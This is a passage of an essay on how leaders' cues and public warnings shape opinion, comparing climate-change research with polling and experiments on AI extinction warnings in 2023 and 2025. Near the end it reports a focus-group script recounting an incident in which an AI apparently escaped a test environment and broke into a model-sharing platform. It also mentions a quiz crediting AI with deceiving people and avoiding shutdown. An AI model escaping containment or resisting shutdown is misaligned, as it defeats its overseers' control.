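A person with three worrying thoughts and one reassuring one will give a worried answer 75% of the time. The same person might answer differently next month without having changed their mind, because the news has brought other thoughts to mind. This may be part of why concern about climate change faded so quickly. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, from The Journalist's Resource, quotes a passage in which Brulle and colleagues called the effects of communication "short lived" and noted that concern was high only while levels of coverage and statements by leaders were both high.

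The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. The table uses invented figures to show how voters respond when Democratic leaders warn about a new danger. The third column shows the response of voters in both parties if Republican leaders agree, and the last column shows the response of Republican voters if their leaders object.

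| Attention to politics | Receives the warning | Persuaded, if own party's leaders agree | Persuaded, if own party's leaders object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20% × 90% = 18% | 20% × 80% = 16% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% × 90% = 45% | 50% × 60% = 30% |
| High | 90% | 90% × 90% = 81% | 90% × 10% = 9% |

When leaders agree, the people who follow politics most closely change their opinions the most, whichever party they support. When leaders are divided, those people split by party, while people who pay little attention hardly differ. In the last column, Republicans who pay moderate attention are the easiest to persuade, because they hear the warning but don't always know that their side rejects it.

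Opinion on climate change followed this pattern closely. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party became a steadily better predictor of environmental concern. The parties' supporters seemed to diverge only as they learned about the issue and their leaders' positions on it. If people were simply learning the science, it would be hard to explain why the gap between the parties grew with knowledge.

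*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution. Scientists agree about both subjects and many American conservatives doubt both, but politicians argue far more about climate change. News consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views of evolution. Tesler also found evidence of political leaders' influence in an experiment and in comparisons across periods and countries.

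### Whether voters follow politicians or choose them

Leaders and their supporters could also come to agree without the leaders persuading anyone. Republicans who worried about the climate might have left the party, or Republicans in Congress might have started voting against climate bills because their voters had already become less concerned. Brulle's index can't rule out either possibility because it tracks national averages, not individuals.

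The political scientist Gabriel Lenz tested whether voters choose politicians who share their policy views or adopt the views of politicians they already support, most fully in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). He used surveys that interviewed the same people more than once, so he could see whether voters who disagreed with their preferred candidate about a policy changed their candidate or their view after a campaign made the policy prominent. In the 2000 presidential campaign, the policy was George W. Bush's plan to let workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. Lenz found that voters who learned where Bush and Gore stood tended to adopt the position of the one they already preferred. There was little sign that they switched candidates over it, and other cases gave similar results.

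The exception was that voters judged politicians on results such as the state of the economy. If that carries over to AI, voters may take their opinions about regulation from their party and still punish that party for mass layoffs.

Lenz's results make it more plausible that Congress led opinion on climate change, but they don't show that any particular statement has a large effect. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues in real news stories barely changed most people's policy views. Many people already know their party's position on a familiar issue, so they learn little from another cue. The effect should be larger when a party first takes a position.

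### How Democratic warnings affected Republicans

Political cues can push people away from the view they promote. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republicans became skeptical of climate science largely in reaction to Democratic politicians who championed it. They measured skepticism using nearly 200 polls, with quarterly figures for 2001 to 2014 and annual ones going back to 1986, and used software to code the messages in news stories. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. Because other things were changing at the same time, Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, which gave further support for a causal effect.

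This seems to contradict Brulle and colleagues, who found that Democratic statements raised concern, but both can be right. If Democrats are 35% of the public and a Democratic speech makes them 6 points more worried, while Republicans are 30% and become 3 points less worried, national concern rises by 1.2 points (0.35 × 6 − 0.30 × 3) even as the gap between the parties grows by 9 points. The two analyses also measured different things, belief that the climate is warming and worry about it, and a person can have either without the other.

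Republicans who never hear a Republican politician mention climate change can still tell which party the issue is associated with from the people who do mention it. If Merkley and Stecula are right, a party's supporters can turn against a warning before their own leaders have said anything about it.

### Al Gore's film and Greta Thunberg

Most of this evidence concerns party leaders as a group. The best cases for one person's influence are Al Gore, the former vice president whose documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and Greta Thunberg, the Swedish student whose school strikes became an international movement.

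*New York Times* mentions of Gore's film had a highly significant positive effect on Brulle's index. Brulle told the television program *Frontline* that the effect came from the news coverage, not from the number of people who saw the film. But newspapers may write more about a climate film when readers are already getting interested, and the film's release overlapped with the period of cooperation in Congress, so the count of mentions can't show how much concern would have risen without Gore.

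*The Al Gore effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) had a better design because it compared areas near showings of *An Inconvenient Truth* with areas farther away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments to cancel out one's own emissions, rose 50% more in zip codes within 10 miles of a showing than in other zip codes. Purchases in the two groups followed similar patterns at other times, so other differences between the areas are less likely to explain the result.

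A 50% rise is large, but so few people bought offsets that a tiny part of the population could account for it. Jacobsen also found little evidence that people who bought because of the film bought again a year later. Jessica Nolan's *An Inconvenient Truth Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010) found that people were more concerned and more willing to cut their emissions after watching the film, but a second study found that willingness didn't necessarily lead to action.

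People still argue about whether Gore also made the issue partisan. The Breakthrough Institute's *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* argues that he did, partly on the grounds that climate messages polarize when the proposed solutions clash with the audience's ideology. Romm replies that the gap between the parties jumped in 2009, three years after the film, and may have narrowed for a while when the film was new. Brulle agreed with Romm. The timing is evidence against a sudden backlash, but it is weaker evidence against a slow one, in which the film helped mark climate change as a Democratic cause and Republicans reacted once their own leaders turned against climate bills.

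The evidence on Thunberg is weaker. *The Greta Thunberg Effect* (Sabherwal, Ballew et al., 2021) surveyed 1,303 US adults and found that those who knew more about Thunberg were more willing to join in collective action on climate change. A stronger belief that people acting together could make a difference explained part of this link. The link held across the political spectrum, though it may have been stronger among liberals, and it remained after controlling for general support for climate activism. But each person was interviewed only once, and people already thinking of joining a protest have good reason to learn about Thunberg, so the survey can't be used to estimate how many people she persuaded.

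One person's film changed some people's behavior for a couple of months, but no study of either figure shows a lasting change in national opinion that researchers can credit to one person.

### Which sources moved opinion on other issues

Climate change might be unusual, but Page, Shapiro and Dempsey's study covered many policies and found strong effects for commentators and experts. They estimated that one supportive story from a commentator was associated with a shift in opinion of about 4 points, compared with about 0.3 for one from a popular president. Presidents are in the news so often that small effects could add up. Interest groups tended to move opinion away from what they wanted.

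All of these are correlations. The best experimental check on them is King, Schneer and White's *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), which randomized the timing of real stories at 48 mostly small news outlets. A few outlets at a time agreed to publish articles on the same broad subject, such as immigration or the environment, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similar weeks the articles would run in. Other events were equally likely to fall in the week with the articles or the week without them, which solves the common-cause problem that affects most of the research on Gore and on Congress.

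In the weeks with the stories, Americans posted about 9% more than usual about the subject on Twitter, an increase over the week equal to about 63% of a normal day's posts. The balance of opinion in those posts moved 2.3 points toward the position the articles took. These are big effects for a handful of small outlets, and they didn't require a famous speaker. But more posts don't necessarily mean that beliefs changed. People who were already worried may simply have had a reason to say so that week.

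### Where AI differs

Republicans and Democrats in Congress had disagreed about the environment for years before the start of Brulle's index. The parties took sides on AI much later, and in YouGov's polls the wide gap between liberals and conservatives opened only after 2023. On Zaller's account, an early warning about AI should have moved attentive people in both parties, but the same warning should divide them once party leaders disagree. Estimates of a laboratory head's influence based on the response in 2023 may therefore be too high for later years.

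Climate change also has no real equivalent of the people who run AI laboratories. The parallel would be the head of an oil company who said on television that oil might kill everyone, but kept drilling for it. Some listeners will find such a warning unusually believable because it seems to go against the speaker's interests. Others will suspect that it is meant to advertise the product's power or to win rules that keep out competitors, and many Americans already distrust AI company leaders. Page and colleagues found that experts moved public opinion toward their views, while interest groups moved it away from theirs. A laboratory head is both an expert and an interested party, and we can't tell from the climate research which role the public will respond to.

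## The warnings of 2023 and 2025

In the spring of 2023, famous scientists and technology executives warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and several of them did so again in the autumn of 2025. Americans became much more concerned about AI in 2023, but their views hardly changed after the later warnings. Comparing the two episodes is a useful test of how much prominent voices influence the public, although 2023 was also ChatGPT's first full year, which may also explain the rise in concern.

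### Who spoke and who heard

The 2023 warnings began with an open letter, dated March 22, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 people soon signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. On May 1, *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading laboratories: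 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The 2025 warnings began on September 16, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. On October 22, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed the statement, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. Other signers included Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

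The 2025 signatories had some apparent advantages. Hinton had won a Nobel Prize since 2023, and people as politically far apart as Bannon and Rice agreed in public, which should help if an unfamiliar belief spreads best when it comes from several separate sources. But the 2023 warnings had the support of laboratory heads, and they came while millions of people were trying a new kind of product.

It is harder to say how many people heard the warnings. Pew Research Center (2023) found that the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in August 2023, but the survey doesn't show whether they had heard about Hinton or about students cheating on essays. Counting news stories or Google searches wouldn't settle this either, because someone who searched for "AI" in May 2023 might have been frightened by a headline or looking for a chatbot.

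Who gets into the news is somewhat clearer, at least for an earlier period. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. But most of the articles were about companies' products and announcements, so the coverage of industry figures mostly wasn't about warnings. That may have changed by 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI became a news story.

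### The one large jump

The best long-running measure of general concern comes from a question about the increased use of AI in daily life. People can say that it makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the full series:

| Year | Mostly excited | Both equally | Mostly concerned |
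|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

The 14-point rise in 2023 is far too large to be due to chance. Each of the two surveys had about 11,000 respondents, and with random samples of that size a change of 1.3 points would have been statistically significant. There has been no change of comparable size since.

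The question can miss some changes, though, because it measures only which feeling is stronger. Someone who is already more concerned than excited can become much more concerned without changing their answer.

Pew Research Center ran its 2022 survey from December 12 to 18, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and found views about the same as the year before, so the release had not alarmed many people straight away. The next survey ran from July 31 to August 6, 2023. The letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all came between the two. So did the release of GPT-4, rival chatbots from Microsoft and Google, a Hollywood writers' strike partly over AI, and many people's first conversation with a chatbot. The warnings and these other events could each have raised concern by August, and the series has no survey in between to help separate their effects.

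Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) breaks down the rise in concern by how much people had heard about AI. Concern rose 16 points among those who had heard a lot, to 47%, and 19 points among those who had heard a little, to 58%. The group that had heard a lot was less worried and was growing, so if concern within each group had stayed at its December level, the national figure would have fallen to about 37%. Greater awareness alone therefore can't explain the rise. People who reported hearing the same amount as before must have been hearing something different or reacting to it differently.

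The rise was also similar across ages, at 13 points for adults under 30 and 16 points for those 50 and over. If using chatbots had been the main cause, younger adults' views would probably have changed more, since they had been following AI more closely. But people can worry about ChatGPT without using it, so this is weak evidence that the warnings caused the rise.

### Polls taken between the events

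Monmouth University Poll (2023) interviewed 805 adults from January 26 to 30, after ChatGPT's release but before the pause letter. By then, 60% had heard of products like ChatGPT. 41% thought AI would do more harm than good, almost the same as the 42% in 2015. ChatGPT's first two months had apparently not made people more pessimistic about AI in general.

In January 2023, 55% of those polled were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. The letter can't have caused this rise because it came later. ChatGPT may not have caused it either, since the two polls were almost eight years apart and worry could have risen before its release.

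That 55% isn't comparable with the 46% that YouGov found in April, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the letter calmed people down. Monmouth interviewed people by phone and found the most worry among those 55 and over (61%, compared with 46% of those under 35). YouGov asked a different question online and found the opposite, with 60% of adults under 30 concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. An age pattern is very unlikely to reverse in ten weeks, so the two polls can't be measuring quite the same thing.

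Another pair of polls shows an even larger difference. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, with entries through 2023) includes a March 2023 survey by the research company Public First, in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a hundred years was 1%. In a Rethink Priorities survey that June, just after the extinction statement, the median estimate was 15% by 2100. But Public First's respondents had only six options, of which 1% was the third lowest, so the answer format alone could explain much of the difference.

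The more reliable evidence comes from questions that the same pollster asked twice. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults in April how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and repeated the question in June. The list also has repeated questions from YouGov and the polling company Ipsos. The table shows them alongside the question on concern and excitement.

| View | Earlier reading | Later reading | Warnings in between |
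|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | Letter, Hinton, extinction statement |
| Government should act to prevent job losses from AI (Ipsos) | 64%, March 2023 | 63%, April 2023 | Letter |
| AI-written text is bad for society (YouGov) | 36%, January 2023 | 34%, May 2023 | Letter, Hinton |
| Worry "a fair amount" about AI in daily life (Rethink Priorities) | 21%, April 2023 | 24%, June 2023 | Hinton, extinction statement |
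| Support a six-month pause on some AI development (YouGov) | 57%, April 2023 | 56%, June 2023 | Hinton, extinction statement |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 46%, April 2023 | 43%, November 2023 | Hinton, extinction statement |

Only answers to the first question changed much. Daily worry rose by about 3 points between April and June, close to the smallest change that samples of that size can detect, and the shares who worried "a lot" and "nearly all the time" stayed at 7% and 1%. If Hinton's departure and the extinction statement had a large effect, it should have shown up in daily worry, support for a pause or fear of extinction, but it didn't show up in any of them.

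The letter's effect is harder to judge. Only the questions about jobs and AI-written text were asked before the letter and again between it and the extinction statement, and neither is about danger in general. The share calling AI-written text good for society rose slightly, from 13% to 19%. So people may have come to like AI-written text more in the same months that they grew more concerned about AI, which would count against the idea that using chatbots caused the concern.

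YouGov also ran an experiment with the letter. From April 7 to 11, it asked 1,000 adults about a six-month pause, and chose at random whether to mention that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. Support was 57% without the mention and 61% with it. In a third group, which also read the critics' case, support was 60%. With about 330 people in each group, a gap of less than roughly 7 points could easily be chance. The results suggest that most supporters of a pause didn't need to be told that prominent people had called for one. The signatories may still have influenced opinion, because some of the people who read no mention of them would already have seen the news.

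### Fear of extinction faded and general concern did not

YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the first reading of concern about AI ending the human race, from a poll of 20,810 adults on April 3, 2023. Respondents had just answered a question that quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks", which might have frightened them. YouGov therefore ran a second poll a week later that left out that question and let people say extinction by AI was impossible. The share who were concerned was 46% in both polls.

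Concern then fell to 43% in a November 2023 YouGov poll, while the share who were not concerned rose from 40% to 47%. MarketingProfs reports that concern was down to 36% in a YouGov poll from late 2024. General concern about AI barely changed over the same period, from 52% to 51%.

Fear of extinction and general concern about AI seem to have had different causes. If so, the warnings of 2023, which were in the news for a few weeks, had a temporary effect on fear of extinction, while ChatGPT, which remained available, produced most of the lasting rise in general concern through its effects on schools, offices and the internet.

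This is the most plausible account, but YouGov's first reading came after the letter, so nobody knows whether 46% was a peak. Fear of extinction could have been just as high in February 2023 and then declined for some other reason, such as people getting used to AI.

### What nobody can separate

These polls cannot show how much of the 14-point rise was due to ChatGPT and how much to the warnings, partly because no poll asked about general concern every month starting in December 2022. Monthly results would have shown whether the rise came before the letter, just after it, or steadily throughout.

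Better polling would not have solved the harder problem of separating the warnings' effect from that of the new AI systems, which helped cause the warnings. The letter's signatories singled out systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Hinton said that recent progress in language models had changed his mind about how soon AI could surpass people. The warnings may also have worked only because listeners had just seen what a chatbot could do. If ChatGPT alone would have raised concern by 6 points, the warnings alone by 1, and the two together by 14, then 7 of those 14 points come from the combination.

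The polls rule out crediting the whole jump in concern to either Hinton and the extinction statement or ChatGPT's release. Daily worry rose by only about 3 points while Hinton and the statement were in the news. Concern hadn't risen two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the share of people expecting more harm than good was unchanged in January. The jump probably happened between February and July, when chatbots were spreading and constant news coverage of them included the warnings.

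### The autumn of 2025

The effect of the 2025 warnings is easier to judge because no product as new as ChatGPT appeared at the same time. The 50% figure for 2025 comes from interviews in June, three months before the book. McClain and Park report 52% for June 22 to 28, 2026, eight months after the superintelligence statement. A 2-point difference between surveys of this size could be due to chance.

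A short-lived reaction could fade within eight months, but YouGov's polls leave less time for that. In March 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to choose words for how they felt about advances in AI; 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned". YouGov's *AI* (2026) repeated the question from March 31 to April 2, 2026, and found the same percentages for both words. The share choosing "skeptical" fell from 44% to 38%, perhaps because AI had become harder to dismiss.

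YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found in January 2026, less than three months after the statement, that 26% expected AI's effects on society to be positive, the same share as in June 2025. YouGov had found 32% in August 2025, the month before the book, but that reading was probably just a high one. Using August as the baseline would therefore probably overstate any loss of confidence after the warnings.

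The opposite mistake is to start the comparison too early. YouGov (2025) reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. The share who thought AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June. Anyone who compared a poll from early 2025 with one from the following winter might credit Yudkowsky and Soares with a change that had already happened before their book came out.

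No poll from that winter is a good measure of whether opinion on the extinction question had changed. YouGov (2026) asked in February and March about "a technology" ending humanity rather than about AI. The Yahoo/YouGov poll on whether AI would destroy humanity began the day after the superintelligence statement, but there is no earlier result to compare it with. Android Central (2025) called the poll's results "downright amazing", and a reader could easily have taken them for a reaction to the news.

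These polls suggest that any lasting effect of the 2025 warnings on general concern was smaller than about 5 points, unless something else was pushing concern down at the same time. An effect of 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

There are also several possible reasons for a small effect. Most people may never have heard of the book or the statement, or they may have heard and not been persuaded. Or the people whom Hinton and Bengio could persuade may already have made up their minds in 2023, in which case a weak response in 2025 would be little evidence of how powerful the original warnings were. These explanations have different implications for the next warning. Researchers could have distinguished them by surveying the same people about AI before and after the statement and asking whether they had heard of it.

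### Did the warnings change what people feared?

A defender of the warnings could reply that general concern is the wrong measure. People didn't need Hinton to tell them that AI might take jobs or spread misinformation. The signatories added the idea that it might kill everyone, along with proposals for preventing that. Both could have gained support among people who were already worried about AI.

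The best evidence for this comes from Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a survey in which Britons could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% just after the extinction statement, and no other cause gained. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from AI rose by 20 points, to 64%. But people were no more likely than before to expect extinction in their lifetimes.

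A change that specific fits the content of the warnings better than everyday use of ChatGPT. But fifteen months passed between the surveys, and a chatbot that converses like a person might have made the idea more believable even without Hinton's warnings. When YouGov asked Britons what came to mind first about AI, only 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential, while 52% mentioned its everyday implications, such as the effect on jobs.

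A 15-point difference between two polls in 2023 may not reflect a real shift in American views on AI policy. In January, 55% told the Monmouth University Poll that they favored a federal agency to regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In April, after the letter, Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question and got 70%. But the two polls also differed on whether AI would do more good than harm, with 9% expecting more good in Monmouth's poll and 48% in Rethink Priorities'. Differences in wording, answer options and samples are a better explanation for that gap than Americans becoming both far more optimistic about AI and far keener to regulate it within three months. They could also account for the higher support for an agency.

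Support for a pause was also much more common than fear of AI. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 51% supported a pause on some AI research, but only 9% thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. Only 4% named AI as the most likely cause of extinction, while 42% named nuclear war. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. Most people who backed a pause evidently had other reasons or thought a small chance of disaster was enough to justify one.

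Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the fullest picture of policy views in 2025. It surveyed 2,000 US adults from September 29 to October 5, about two weeks after the book came out. In the survey, 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or be developed only after developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. That includes 30% who chose "never". Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven.

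The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey and published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) on October 19, three days before releasing its superintelligence statement. The main finding closely matched the statement's demands. This doesn't justify dismissing the survey, since the questions gave both sides, and 67% agreed that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI. But respondents first read a description saying that many AI researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps months or even weeks. The survey therefore measured opinion after a short briefing rather than the views people already held.

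People who scored higher on a quiz about AI were more worried about it. Among high scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and can already act to avoid being shut down. Those answers may be right, but someone who had been listening to the warnings would also give them. The score therefore partly measures agreement with the people giving the warnings, which explains some of its link with worry. The result doesn't establish that informing the public would alarm it.

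The survey also has no earlier wave, so it can't show that the book, or the 2023 warnings, changed anyone's view of policy. The nearest comparison is the 57% who supported a six-month pause in April 2023. Two years later, a slightly larger share supported a stronger demand, an immediate pause until safety is proven. Opinion may have hardened, or adding the word "safety" to the question may have raised support.

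## Experiments that show people a warning about AI

Polls can't separate the effect of the 2023 warnings from that of the chatbots that helped prompt them, but an experiment can isolate the effect of reading a warning. Researchers randomly choose some people to read one, give the rest (the control group) nothing to read, and then ask everyone the same questions. ChatGPT, the economy and the week's news affect both groups equally, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the warning. The control group's answers provide an estimate of how the others would have answered without it.

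### What a warning changes

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the three largest of these experiments, run online between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so they differed in subject but little in style.

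The headlines about existential danger led people to rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rose by 0.31, only about 3% of the range. That last result was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% standard by luck alone.

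So the effect is probably real but small. The question also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so someone could give a higher answer just because they now thought AI was more powerful, without thinking extinction was more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

The experiments mainly tested a common complaint about extinction warnings, that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, but the larger third study found no such drop. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, even right after reading five headlines about the end of humanity.

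*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about the dangers of AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so respondents saw each message about three times. Jobs was the strongest theme, and children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, followed by inequality and mental health. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

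This ranking of messages can't show whether any of them changed an opinion. One theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. A person who finds extinction alarming and unemployment slightly more alarming will choose unemployment every time the two appear together. The winning theme also may not lead to much action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

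The two sets of results are fairly consistent. A warning about extinction can slightly raise people's estimate of the danger without making it as pressing to them as their job or their children. Similarly, a quarter of voters could think extinction likely and still leave AI out of their top two issues.

### Audiences who choose to listen

An event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026 seems to have had a much bigger effect. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked the audience for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded.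 Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from 50% to 70%.

That 20-point rise makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer from lowest to highest, so a single person crossing the line at 60% can move it by 20 points. The average rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

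Newcomers changed their minds the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

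The groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers' estimates didn't rise more just because they had more room to rise. But participants reported their familiarity only after the event, and people who have just learned a lot may underestimate how much they knew beforehand. The expert row depends on two people.

The same talk might not move the country by 12 points, even though most Americans know little about these arguments. The 15 newcomers had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title. The audience's median estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 11% for a similar question in AI Impacts' survey of Americans. 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll of voters in July 2023. People who come to such a talk are probably easier to persuade than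 people who stay at home, but nobody knows by how much.

The event also had no control group. People who have just heard about a danger for an hour may feel they ought to report more worry, even anonymously. An audience at some other talk about AI might have raised its estimates too. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 didn't fill in the second. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise was 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

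In a pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans read one of four short texts about AI risk and answer questions, which took about three minutes in total. Of these readers, 79% said the text had made them more concerned. But the study had no control group, 20 of the readers were Wilson's friends and family, and readers judged their own change of mind. Many people will politely tell a researcher that an article affected them. When Hoes and Gilardi compared readers with non-readers, the difference was about a quarter of a point.

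### Whether it matters who gives the warning

To measure a speaker's effect, researchers have to keep the warning the same and change only the name attached to it. Published experiments that do this with AI warnings are hard to find, especially ones that compare a scientist, an executive and a politician giving the same warning about catastrophe.

The best recent experiment is about AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans a positive text, a negative text or no text, and attributed the texts to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a journalist. The choice of messenger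 made a difference to only one of the many outcomes measured, the appeal of AI-enabled refrigerators.

This suggests that the content of a warning matters much more than its source, at least when the source is an unnamed professional. Geoffrey Hinton or a president might still have more effect than a reporter. Brodeur and colleagues also found that beliefs are easier to change than policy views. The negative text raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length.

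In *Expertise and emotion*, a Chinese experiment, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 university students fictitious negative posts about AI on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Some posts appeared under profiles modeled on real experts, including scientists and AI executives, and others under profiles of popular users without such expertise. Surprisingly, students rated AI as more useful after reading the experts' posts (4.77 out of 7) than after reading the others (4.58).

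Liu and colleagues suggest that distrust of experts led students to resist the message. An AI executive's profile may instead remind readers how capable AI is. Every group read negative posts, so the experiment can't show that criticism from experts made AI seem more useful than it had before. Tone had a larger effect. Emotional posts led to a usefulness rating of 4.83, compared with 4.52 for calmer ones, and also made students more anxious about AI. A frightening post can apparently make a technology seem both more dangerous and more impressive, so a warning from the head of an AI laboratory may do the same. But this was a small group of Chinese students, and American voters may react differently.

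Americans say they trust some speakers more than others. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, the sources they trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. Researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mostly because they doubt AI scientists' prudence. However, people may still be persuaded by someone they say they don't trust.

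Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the only test here that named the heads of AI laboratories. In two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, participants turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI escaped a test environment and broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Participants stopped treating catastrophic risk as far-fetched, and many were horrified.

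This is weak evidence that incidents persuade better than famous people, because Engagious didn't assign the scripts at random and changed other parts of the script between rounds. The second version also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made skeptics more receptive. Even if the incident did persuade people, most participants had never heard of it before their session, so somebody had to tell them about it first.

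*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains data from a larger comparison of speakers. In this April 2026 experiment, 635 Chinese adults read a post about an AI risk from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The description of the data includes no results. With only about 106 people per source, the experiment would probably miss small differences between speakers.

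### What remains a month later

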